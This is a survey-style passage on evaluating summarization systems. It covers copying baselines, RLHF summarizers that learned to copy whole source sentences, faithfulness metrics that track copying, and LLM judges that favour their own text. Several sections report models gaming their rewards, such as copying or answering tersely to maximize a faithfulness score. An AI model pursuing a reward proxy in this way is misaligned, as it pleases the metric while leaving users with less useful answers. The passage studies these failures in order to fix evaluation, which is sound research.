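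Novelty is also a proxy that is easy to game. Kryściński and colleagues showed this with a baseline that inserted random words into finished summaries, which raised the novelty score and lowered ROUGE slightly. Their raters judged readability and relevance but not faithfulness, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new phrases were true.

The simplest copying system is lead-3, the baseline that returns an article's first three sentences. On news, it benefits not only from the way journalists order their facts but also from their well-written sentences. The references helped too. Grusky and colleagues divided their collection into thirds by how much the references copied, and compared lead-3 with a pointer-generator trained on the same collection:

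| References | Lead-3, ROUGE-1 | Pointer-generator, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 53.1 | 39.1 |
| Mixed | 25.2 | 25.5 |
| Abstractive | 13.7 | 14.7 |

Lead-3's whole advantage came from the references that copied most. On the other two groups it was slightly behind.

However, people also liked lead-3. Three raters judged each system's summaries of 60 articles for informativeness, relevance, fluency and coherence. Lead-3 had the highest average score, 4.08, followed by TextRank, which also extracts whole sentences, at 3.81.

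Another baseline shows that raters were not simply rewarding overlap. It used the reference to find phrases that also appeared in the article, then returned only those phrases, strung together. It scored 88.5 on ROUGE-1, against 30.5 for lead-3, but its average rating was only 3.08. Unlike ROUGE, which gives credit for any copied words, the raters gave credit for copied sentences.

### A reward model that favoured copying

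The year before Stiennon and colleagues published their results, much the same team at OpenAI trained summarizers on human preferences and ended up with models that copied from the source. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Labelers hired through Scale AI read a Reddit post or a CNN/Daily Mail article and chose the best of four summaries. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, then trained the policy against it with a KL penalty.

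The researchers collected the labels online, with labelers judging summaries from the current policy while it was still training. They retrained the reward model 19 times during this process. In the main experiment, they trained the policy without any reference summaries. They trained a second version first to imitate the references and then on human feedback.

With 60,000 labels, the main policy copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time on Reddit and 98 per cent of the time on CNN/Daily Mail. It had no special mechanism for copying, but it copied selectively. On news, 78 per cent of its summaries began with the article's first three words, but only 1.4 per cent did when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". Ziegler and colleagues called the policies "smart copiers". They added that GPT-2 also skipped such openings before fine-tuning, so the reward model may have taught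 the policy only to copy.

Labelers preferred the copying policy's summaries to the human references 96 per cent of the time on Reddit and 84 per cent on CNN/Daily Mail. They also preferred the copying policy to the version that began with imitation, by 80 to 20 per cent on Reddit and 74 to 26 per cent on CNN/Daily Mail. ROUGE scores put the two versions in the opposite order, with 37.4 for the copying policy on CNN/Daily Mail and 40.1 for the other version. Even after 60,000 labels, the copying policy lost to lead-3, a rule that needs no training, which labelers preferred 55 per cent of the time on Reddit and 60 per cent on news.

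The researchers then checked 30 summaries from each model on each collection, counting a summary as accurate only if the source supported all its statements.

| Model | Whole sentences copied, Reddit | Whole sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | – | – | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Imitation | – | – | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then human feedback | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
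| Human feedback only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The models that paraphrased did it badly. They swapped names or joined parts of different sentences in ways that made them false.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers told labelers to penalize summaries for including information that wasn't in the text, but did not mention copying. GPT-2 already copied occasionally. Labelers chose the copied summaries because they were accurate, so training made copying more common.

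But this doesn't explain why labelers so strongly preferred both the policy and lead-3 to human-written summaries. The second explanation is that labelers mainly checked for copying instead of judging what the researchers had in mind. Checking for copying is faster, because it takes seconds to see whether a sentence appears in the source and much longer to decide whether a paraphrase is right. Online collection made the shortcut hard to catch, because a poor labeler's choices could enter the training data before anyone noticed.

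The agreement figures support the second explanation. On a sample of Reddit comparisons, two of the researchers picked the same summary out of four 61 per cent of the time, but a researcher and a labeler did so only 38 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25. (The paper's main text puts the second figure at 46 per cent, which its appendix gives as the agreement between two labelers.)

Later evidence suggests the labelers' taste was more defensible on news. Stiennon and colleagues found that their carefully trained labelers also rated lead-3 above the CNN/Daily Mail references, and went through 143 of these judgments to find out why. In 20 of them, lead-3 had won by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The reference left out a key point in 13 of those 20, often because the news site had written its highlights for readers who had already seen the headline, and in 10 it contained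 information that was not in the article. A labeler who read closely could reasonably have preferred the copied sentences.

Reddit is different because the opening of a post seldom gives away the point of the story. Even so, Ziegler and colleagues' labelers preferred lead-3 to the references 97 per cent of the time. In a study a year later, simple extractive baselines did poorly with trained labelers, though the comparison isn't exact because that study had removed very short and very long references. I find the 97 per cent figure hard to explain unless some labelers took a shortcut.

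### Closer work with labelers

One of two changes Stiennon and colleagues made in response was to replace online collection with large batches. After labelers judged a batch of summaries, the researchers retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, then trained a new policy against it. This left time to check the labels before using them.

They also worked much more closely with the labelers. In paid training, new labelers learned which summary the researchers had chosen in some comparisons, and why. About 10 to 20 per cent of each labeler's later comparisons came from a shared pool so the researchers could measure agreement. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room, at office hours or on video calls, and the researchers dismissed the worst performers. They paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removed one incentive to hurry. Under the new instructions, labelers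 also considered whether a summary was concise and served the same purpose as the post, two qualities that copied sentences often lack.

The resulting 77 per cent agreement between labelers and researchers isn't directly comparable with the 38 per cent of 2019, because labelers now chose between two summaries instead of four, so guessing would be right half the time. Comparing each figure with how often the researchers agreed among themselves is more informative. Labelers were 23 points below that rate in 2019 and four points above it in 2020.

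Stiennon and colleagues measured copying as the share of a summary's word pairs that appear in the post in the same order. This share also fell for their 6.7-billion-parameter policy, from 48.9 per cent in the imitation-trained model it started from to 46.0 per cent. For the 1.3-billion-parameter policy it rose slightly, from 49.0 to 53.3 per cent, but neither policy came close to copying whole posts.

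Not all of this can be credited to the labelers. The 2020 policies started from imitation-trained models, and in 2019 that starting point alone was associated with a fall in whole-sentence copying on Reddit from 71 to 6 per cent. The later models were also larger and better at paraphrasing. No experiment combined the new labels with the old starting point, so their effects have not been separated. The labelers still leaned slightly towards copying. They chose the summary that copied more in 58 per cent of comparisons between summaries from the smaller imitation-trained model, and in 53 per cent of those between summaries from the larger feedback-trained policy.

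### Faithfulness metrics that track density

Automatic faithfulness checks may have this problem too, although they are meant to compare meanings. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, tested two of the best, the entailment-based metrics FactCC and DAE. They suspected that both relied on a spurious correlate, a feature that accompanies quality in the test data but wouldn't in a more carefully chosen set. Their example is a test of dialogue systems in which every reply is either professional writing or ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would do very well on that test without assessing the dialogue itself.

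The human ratings are SummEval's expert ratings, which cover 16 systems, including lead-3. FactCC's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings of faithfulness but 0.59 with density. DAE's correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC.

Durmus and colleagues then checked how often each score ranked two systems in the same order as people did. They did this for all pairs of systems and for pairs within a group they called abstractive and faithful, where every system had a human rating above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30.

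| Score | All pairs of systems | Pairs of abstractive, faithful systems |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC's method with a newer language model | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same, trained not to use density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

When systems are nearly equal in quality, accuracy should drift towards the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss, but here it fell below that. Within this group, the system that copied more was usually the one that people found less faithful, so density often favoured the wrong system, as did metrics that had learned to reward copying.

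The last row shows the correction. Durmus and colleagues trained a network with two outputs, one predicting whether a summary was faithful and the other predicting its density. Both used the same internal representation of the article and summary. Training adjusted this representation to improve the faithfulness prediction and worsen the density prediction, so the network had to predict faithfulness from evidence that didn't reveal how much the summary copied. The correlation between its faithfulness scores and density was 0.28.

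The fair comparison is with the row above, which used the same model and data without the second output. Adding that output raised accuracy from 27.7 to 59.2 per cent among the abstractive, faithful systems. Accuracy also rose over all pairs, although removing a useful clue could easily have lowered it. The metric still misranked about two pairs in five among the abstractive, faithful systems, which are the ones developers most need to compare.

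### Copying under a faithfulness reward

A metric that favours copying does more damage as a reward. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied this in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers a question from passages that a search has retrieved. The usual faithfulness reward is the share of an answer's sentences that an automatic checker finds supported by the passages. If s_a is the share of supported sentences among those the model writes itself, s_c the share among those it copies, and ρ the proportion of sentences it copies, then

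reward = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

In one dataset, human annotators marked 12.2 per cent of newly written sentences as unsupported, and 1.9 per cent of copied ones. At those rates, a model that went from copying a fifth of its sentences to copying four-fifths would raise its reward from 0.90 to 0.96, even though the sentences it wrote itself were no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B in several ways and tested it on the question-answering dataset ASQA. They counted a word as copied if it belonged to a run of at least five words that matched the source. An "empty" sentence is one that the checker accepts given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

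| Training | Reward | Words copied | Average words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty on copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The plain reward almost reached its maximum while the answers shrank to about one short sentence, mostly copied. The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. With the penalty on copying, the model declined to answer most questions. Li and colleagues had seen something similar when they subtracted a penalty for length.

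Part of the problem is that the training algorithm, GRPO, gives every sentence in an answer the same credit, so a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more probable along with the rest. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would have made 72 per cent of the copied ones more probable, a similar share to the 76 per cent for sentences that the model wrote itself and the passages supported.

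Pham and colleagues propose scoring each sentence separately. A sentence gets no reward if at least half its words are copied, if the question alone is enough to support it, or if the passages don't support it. Training then compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question, so a refusal or an empty sentence ranks at the bottom instead of being a safe choice.

They tested this on four models and five sets of questions. At the median, the error rate among sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38 per cent, and the number of supported ones per answer rose by 46 per cent. Copying and refusals fell in every case. Human annotators, working without the automatic checker, found 24.8 per cent of one trained model's sentences unsupported, down from 33.2 per cent. The new method's faithfulness reward averaged 90.6 over all tests, lower than the 92.7 for ordinary training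 with a KL penalty, but two LLM judges preferred the new method's answers.

The judges rated those answers about level with the untrained models', so training made the answers more reliable but not more appealing overall. The copy test also detects only exact wording, so a copied sentence with every fifth word changed would count as original. Pham and colleagues found fewer near-copies after training in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and test set, but a policy trained for longer might learn to exploit this gap. Because declining to answer earns no reward, the models also refused less often even when the passages did not contain the answer.

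### Whether copying is a fault

Someone who values accuracy above all might not object to a system that copies. Of the models that Ziegler and colleagues trained, the copying policy was the only one a reader could have trusted. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) takes this position and trains models to copy more from the passages they receive, based on the observation that answers with more copying contain fewer hallucinations. With only 365 training examples, the method improved results by 12.2 to 24.5 per cent on FaithEval, a test of whether models stick to the text they are given. The paper argues that copied text serves as its own evidence because there is no paraphrase to verify.

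Some tasks require exact wording, such as quoting a clause from a contract, and models don't always manage this unaided. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) describes a method that controls whether the model copies and where it stops as it writes, so that the quotation matches the source character for character. Pham and colleagues accept that ordinary faithfulness rewards already suit applications where users want verbatim quotes.

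Copying serves other readers less well. The first summary in the airport example omits the passengers. Copying both source sentences would include them but save no space, while the second summary covers the closure and the passengers in 11 words. Pham and colleagues also cite a study of AI search engines in which more precise citations were associated with more copying and with answers people found less useful. A copied sentence can also mislead if the sentence that explained it is missing.

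The two sides disagree more about the task than about the facts. Both find that copied text is better supported than text a model writes itself. A reward based only on support rises whether the model writes more carefully or copies instead of writing. Developers can tell which has happened by also measuring coverage or density, which takes little extra work.

Accuracy has also come to depend less on copying. In 2019, the version of GPT-2 that paraphrased Reddit posts summarized only 11 out of 30 accurately, so copying was close to the only way to be accurate. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained a larger model that copied slightly less than the imitation-trained model it started from, and labelers still rated its summaries as more accurate.

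## Automatic judges that favour text like their own

A metric that rewards copying does so no matter which system copied. Metrics built on language models can favour some systems' summaries over others', because the model that scores a summary may also have written it, or may have learned from the same data as the model that did.

A judge is independent of a writer if its score depends on the quality of the text and not on who wrote it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studies the most obvious failure of independence, *self-preference*, in which a language model scores its own text above other texts that people consider equally good. The comparison with people is essential because if GPT-4 writes better summaries than Llama 2, a GPT-4 judge ought to prefer them. The share of votes it gives itself therefore doesn't show whether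 it is biased.

### How a language model scores a summary

One method uses the probability that a model gives to the text. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, do this with BART, a network that many summarizers are built on. For a source x and a summary with words y₁ to y_m,

score = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log p(y_m | y₁ … y_(m−1), x)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that BART gives to the next word, given the source and the summary so far. Suppose that after "A storm" it gives "closed" a probability of 0.5 and "shut" 0.05. The logarithms are −0.7 and −3.0, so a summary that uses "shut" loses 2.3 points on that word, even though the two words mean the same. BART writes summaries by picking words to which it gives a high probability, so its own summaries tend to score well whether or not they are good.

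Yuan and colleagues also use the formula with references. They treat the probability of the summary given the reference as a kind of precision, and the probability of the reference given the summary as a kind of recall. Only the version that conditions on the source is reference-free.

The other method is to ask for a rating. In *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), the prompt describes a quality such as coherence, the model writes its own list of evaluation steps, and it then rates the summary from 1 to 5. Whole numbers produce many ties, so the final score weights each rating by its probability:

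score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5

GPT-4 did not provide these probabilities, so the researchers asked it for 20 ratings and used how often each rating appeared instead. Twelve 4s and eight 3s would give a score of 3.6. On SummEval, the GPT-4 version had an average summary-level Spearman correlation of 0.51 with expert ratings, compared with 0.39 for BARTScore and 0.19 for ROUGE-1.

A prompted rating may still favour machine text, even though it doesn't reward probable words directly. Liu, Iter and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 score GPT-3.5's summaries and the freelance writers' summaries that Zhang and colleagues had collected. They grouped the pairs by whether people preferred the writer's summary, preferred GPT-3.5's or liked both equally. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries the higher average score in all three groups, including the one where people preferred the writers'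 summaries. The researchers suggest that a model may use the same idea of a good summary for writing and judging. They note that people hardly agreed with one another about these pairs, so the human verdicts are a weak standard.

### A reference-free metric as a summarizer

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that the problem affects reference-free metrics in general. A summarizer scores each possible summary of a source and searches for the highest-scoring one. A reference-free metric also scores summaries of a source, so running the same kind of search on it turns it into a summarizer. No other system can beat this summarizer on the metric, and a system that writes better summaries will lose points for writing differently.

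Their clearest example comes from translation. The German sentence "er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater" means that a man has quite a hangover, but "Kater" can also mean a tomcat. Prism-src, a metric based on a translation model, gave the correct human translation −1.6 and gave a higher score, −0.4, to one in which the man "has only one powerful cat".

To build summaries that QuestEval, the question-based metric described earlier, would score highly, the researchers repeatedly added whichever source sentence raised the score most. The resulting summaries had higher QuestEval scores than any system in SummEval or REALSumm, but on REALSumm their ROUGE-2 scores were among the lowest. How closely other systems' summaries resembled these high-scoring ones had an average correlation of 0.88 with the systems' QuestEval scores, so using QuestEval was much like using the high-scoring summaries as references.

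QuestEval also scored the human-written reference summaries below those of nearly every system. Deutsch and colleagues treat this as a bias against human writing, but that interpretation is less convincing here because the references came from CNN/Daily Mail, and people have also rated that dataset's references poorly.

The argument is also weaker than it may seem. A careful human reader could score summaries from the source alone, and searching for the one that reader would score highest would produce an excellent summary. The problem depends on how far a metric's highest-scoring text is from good text. COMET-QE, a translation metric trained on human ratings, had a milder bias against human translations than Prism-src did. Deutsch and colleagues also acknowledge an earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues, which found no sign that similarity to Prism-src's own output had distorted the metric's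 ranking of systems.

A reward model is closer to COMET-QE, because it learns from human judgments and needs no reference. But training a policy against it is the kind of search that Deutsch and colleagues describe. They recommend using reference-free metrics to diagnose how a system behaves, not as scores to maximize, which is how training uses a reward.

### Metrics that share a model with the summarizer

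*SMART* (Amplayo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that BARTScore has a large bias toward BART's summaries on the SummEval systems. BART's summaries scored −1.40, while the other systems averaged −2.30 (standard deviation 0.31). After BARTScore was further trained on CNN/Daily Mail, BART scored −0.49 and the others averaged −1.70 (standard deviation 0.25). BART's lead grew from about three standard deviations to nearly five.

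*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) reports that experts rated BART's summaries highly, but only slightly above T5's. The average ratings over four qualities were 4.57 out of 5 for BART and 4.52 for T5. The paper's own study used 20 metrics built on BART, T5, GPT and Cohere models to score summaries of 500 articles from CNN/Daily Mail and 500 from XSum. The metrics tended to favour summaries from the model they were built on, most strongly when its size and training data also matched. The bias was weaker when the metric compared summaries with a reference instead of the source.

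A metric was not necessarily independent of the summarizer it scored just because they were different models. T5 metrics trained on XSum preferred summaries from BART models also trained on XSum over summaries from T5 models that were not. Shared training data had a stronger effect here than a shared design. It is also harder to check, since companies seldom publish their training data.

### Bias or better text

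Panickssery and colleagues compared three models that were better matched in ability: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, with a score of 0.5 meaning no preference. If two models agreed about which of them wrote better, their scores for their own summaries would add up to 1. The total was higher than 1 for every pair, so quality alone can't explain both preferences.

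GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries 73.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, the models' self-preference rose in line with recognition. The researchers regard this as evidence, though not proof, that recognition causes the preference.

A more direct approach is to use tasks with checkable answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming with those of seven other models. They looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was seldom the wrong one, so when it preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 97 per cent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86 per cent of the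 time.

Even the second figure doesn't prove self-preference. A model that solved a problem incorrectly may not recognize the correct solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model and measured

self-preference = P(vote for own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer)

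They repeated four earlier studies this way, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues. On average, about 90 per cent of the measured self-preference disappeared.

| Judge and task | Votes for own inferior answer | Difference from another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN/Daily Mail | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/Daily Mail | 46.8% | −22.2 points |
| GPT-4, XSum | 47.2% | −22.8 points |
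| GPT-3.5, XSum | 50.0% | −19.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

On summaries, the judges were less likely to vote for their own inferior text than for another model's. The samples are small, between 59 and 173 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. This comparison also can't detect a preference that language models share. If GPT-4 overrated all machine-written text equally, it would be more likely to vote for both its own inferior summaries and another model's, and the difference would stay the same.

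### Machine summaries against human ones

In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for such a shared preference. They selected 562 articles with human summaries of 95 to 105 words from CNN/Daily Mail and another collection, WikiSum, and asked five models for summaries of about 100 words. The similar lengths limited the effect of the preference for length described earlier. Nine judges chose between the human summary and a machine summary of the same article. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its choice changed with the order. The experiment covered 6,744 machine summaries and more than 94,000 judgments.

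The researchers measured overlap with the human summary by averaging two ROUGE scores and two BLEU scores, all of which count shared words and phrases. The summaries rarely scored above 0.55, so the researchers added closer matches by having models rephrase the human summary while keeping its long phrases.

The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap. All but the smallest judge chose the machine summary more often as overlap fell, even when a model with only 1 billion parameters had written it. As overlap rose, ties became more common, with smaller judges tending to pick whichever summary came first and larger ones whichever came last.

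Part of this trend is expected, because judges have little reason to prefer either of two nearly identical summaries. But if the judges had no preference for machine text, both sides should have had more clear wins as the pairs became less similar, and only the machine summaries did. The machine summaries may often have been better, though the study had no human raters to check this. People have previously preferred model summaries to the CNN/Daily Mail references.

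The judges were also small. Eight had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, and the ninth was GPT-4o mini, whose size is undisclosed but estimated by one outside source at 8 billion. Larger judges don't clearly share the pattern. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five models both wrote and judged summaries, but their judgements of their own summaries were not counted. Human raters preferred the human summaries 70 to 95 per cent of the time, and all the model judges also rated the human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness. These judges scored each quality separately, while those in the experiment by Fang and colleagues only named the better summary, so the results may differ because of the question asked as well as the models used.

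Among stronger models, self-preference hasn't disappeared. *MemoryCD* (2026) had three leading models of 2025 score one another's summaries of product reviews:

| Writer | GPT-5 as judge | Claude 4 Sonnet as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Average without own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.20 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.7 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 5.65 |

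Every judge scored its own summaries highest, so a developer who used only one judge would have ranked that judge's model first. The judges may have recognized their own summaries or just had different preferences, but the ranking would be equally unreliable either way.

By contrast, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no self-preference among summaries of matched length. Only one of its four judges had written summaries, and the study had no human ratings. It could have detected a self-preference about as large as the ordinary disagreement between judges, but not a smaller one, and that disagreement was considerable. For example, GPT-4o mini rated one large Qwen model's summaries at least 13 points above the consensus, while an open OpenAI model rated them at least 10 points below it.

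### Training summarizers on a judge's feedback

A general preference for machine text does less harm in a reward than in an evaluation. In reinforcement learning, only differences between the scores of a policy's own summaries matter. Those summaries are all machine text, so adding the same bonus to each changes nothing. A judge's preference for its own style does affect training, because some of the policy's summaries will be closer to that style than others. Liu, Iter and colleagues warn that models rewarded this way could fit their own evaluation criteria instead of the true ones.

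The general preference matters more when the training data mix different kinds of writer. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) collected summaries of 14,000 texts, written by three older models such as BART and ten large language models. Llama 3 models scored the summaries in four ways. The researchers paired high-scoring summaries with lower-scoring ones and used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 92,000 pairs from each scoring method.

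Human annotators checked 70 summaries from each resulting model. In the table, completeness is the share of key facts that a summary includes, and conciseness is the share of its sentences that contain a key fact.

| Feedback | Share of preferred summaries by older models | Faithful sentences | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.2% | 63.6% | 78.4% |
| Small judge, one overall score | 10.7% | 86.8% | 66.9% | 82.6% |
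| Large judge, one overall score | 6.2% | 94.7% | 67.5% | 84.0% |
| Large judge, three scores | 5.1% | 92.5% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
| Large judge, each sentence and key fact checked | 19.3% | 98.0% | 69.7% | 95.9% |

The older models made up 3 of the 13 systems, or 23 per cent, but supplied a far smaller share of the summaries preferred under overall scoring. When the same large judge checked sentences and facts one by one, it picked the older models' summaries three times as often, and its scores agreed better with human ratings. Much of its preference for newer models therefore came from how it was asked to score the summaries.

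Even the biased scores from the large judge improved the summaries, probably because the newer models usually wrote better ones. The only feedback that reduced faithfulness came from the small judge, which was also the model that the researchers were training. It gave most summaries a 3 or a 4, so weak judgment may explain the decline without any self-preference.

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so the policy could not keep searching for text that the judge overrated. Song and colleagues also trained a reward model on the detailed scores and used it with PPO, which does allow such a search. The summaries became slightly worse than before training, as measured by automatic evaluation. The researchers blame the reward model's difficulty in assessing summaries accurately, and the two experiments used different settings, so the result can't be attributed to self-preference.

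### What the remedies correct

Showing the judge each pair of summaries in both orders is easy and necessary. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25 per cent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58 per cent and Llama 2 in 89 per cent. But swapping corrects only for position, and the judges in the experiment by Fang and colleagues still favoured machine summaries after the order was swapped.

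Having the judge reason before giving its verdict helps less reliably. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. With the control that Roytburg and colleagues added, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models sometimes showed more self-preference when they reasoned first.

A panel of different models deals better with self-preference. In *MemoryCD*, averaging the three judges' scores produced the same ranking as ROUGE-L, and leaving out each model's score for itself does not change that ranking. But a panel can't remove a bias that its members share. The experiment by Fang and colleagues used judges from six developers, and nearly all the judges were biased in the same direction.

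References give the judge a standard that no model wrote, which may be why Liu, Moosavi and Lin found less bias with them. The benefit depends on the quality of the references. When Amplayo and colleagues compared summaries only with the original CNN/Daily Mail references, the best version of their metric had an average correlation of −0.12 with human ratings. Using the best-rated system's summaries as references raised the correlation to 0.34. A reward that needs references also limits training to texts that someone has already summarized.

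Of these remedies, only human checks can reveal a preference that all the models share, but they are expensive. Song and colleagues cite a cost of more than $30,000 for detailed ratings of 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each. At that price, rating all 125,000 summaries in their dataset would cost nearly $1.9 million, but rating the 420 they had people check would cost about $6,000.

That small sample was enough to test the main result. The automatic evaluation used a large Llama 3 model and the same detailed method as the best feedback, so it was not independent of the training. It showed an average gain of 10.3 percentage points over the untrained model, and the human annotators found 10.5.

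## Scoring by content units and checklists

Song and colleagues got better feedback from the same judge when it checked sentences and key facts one at a time instead of giving each summary an overall score. Summarization researchers had worked this way with human judges since 2004. They divide content into statements, called content units, and ask only whether a summary contains each one, or whether it is true. These narrow questions leave less room for a judge's taste in style. But someone still has to choose the statements and decide how to turn the answers into a score, and a policy trained on that score will respond to both choices.

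### Building a pyramid

*Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) introduced the Pyramid method as a replacement for DUC's coverage score, which relied on a single reference summary and on assessors' estimates. These estimates were inconsistent, with assessors agreeing with their own earlier judgments only 82 per cent of the time.

The Pyramid method starts with several people summarizing the same articles. An annotator looks for content that recurs across their summaries, whatever the wording, and records each piece as a unit no longer than a clause. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that express it. For one DUC topic, all four summaries reported that two Libyans had been accused of the Lockerbie bombing, so that unit has a weight of 4. Three of them dated the indictment to 1991, so the date has a weight of 3. The units form a pyramid when sorted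 by weight, with a few at the top that everyone mentioned and many at the bottom that only one person mentioned.

To score a new summary, an annotator marks the units it expresses and adds up their weights. Content found in none of the references counts as zero.

The weights measure importance by what people chose to include, which works only if enough people write summaries. Nenkova and Passonneau collected ten summaries for each of three topics and compared small pyramids with pyramids built from nine summaries. With a single reference, a summary's score could vary by up to 0.5 depending on who wrote the reference, and 35 per cent of comparisons between two summaries were wrong. With four references, the error rate was 14 per cent, and the remaining errors no longer ranked the worse summary higher. Nenkova and Passonneau recommend four or five references.

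### What the denominator rewards

A longer summary can fit in more units, so the total weight has to be divided by something. Suppose four people summarize the storm story. All four report that the storm closed the airport (weight 4). Three say how long the closure lasted, and three mention the stranded passengers (weight 3 each). Two mention the day, two mention the diverted flights, and two mention the reopening (weight 2 each).

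The original Pyramid score divides a summary's total by the highest total possible with the same number of units. A summary that reports only the closure and the day has 4 + 2 = 6 points. The best two-unit summary would have 4 + 3 = 7, so the first summary scores 6/7.

*The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) added a "modified" score, which divides a summary's total by the best total possible with the average number of units in a reference summary. If that average is four, the best total is 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 12, and the same short summary scores only 6/12.

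| Summary | Weights | Original score | Modified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure only | 4 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| Closure, day | 4, 2 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| Closure, duration, day, reopening | 4, 3, 2, 2 | 11/12 = 0.92 | 11/12 = 0.92 |
| The same four, plus two statements from no reference | 4, 3, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 11/16 = 0.69 | 11/12 = 0.92 |

The denominator determines whether a longer summary scores higher. Under the original score, a single well-chosen statement gets full marks, and padding lowers the score. The modified score increases with every additional unit from the pyramid and has no penalty for padding. A summary with all six units would score 16/12, though Nenkova and colleagues never saw a score above 1 in practice.

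They preferred the modified score after using both in DUC 2005. Its correlations with two assessors' responsiveness grades were 0.81 and 0.90, compared with 0.77 and 0.86 for the original. The modified score also took less work, because annotators didn't have to divide up the parts of a summary that matched nothing. Ignoring those parts did little harm in DUC, where every summary had the same 250-word limit, but without a limit the formula would encourage a policy to keep writing.

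### Crowd workers and atomic units

Building and applying a pyramid takes trained people a long time. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (Shapira, Gabay and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version for crowd workers, usually called LitePyramid. Two workers each wrote eight short statements from every reference summary. With four references per topic, about 51 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, and they sampled 32. Five workers then decided whether a summary implied each statement, and the summary's score was the share of statements that a majority judged it to imply.

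LitePyramid keeps the references and the yes-or-no question but drops the weights. Nobody merges statements that mean the same thing, so a fact that several references mention is more likely to enter the sample, perhaps more than once. On DUC 2006 data, LitePyramid's system scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.74 with the expert Pyramid scores, compared with 0.60 for experts' responsiveness grades. On half the DUC 2005 topics, both correlations were 0.81. Evaluating one system on 20 topics cost $108. For some topics, the sample of 32 statements missed important information. Shapira and colleagues also point out that their method, like the Pyramid, mainly measures recall.

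Liu and colleagues used smaller units for the RoSE benchmark. Each Atomic Content Unit states one fact from the reference summary, plus only the context needed to understand it. The researchers wrote all 21,800 units themselves, and crowd workers only checked which units appeared in each summary being evaluated.

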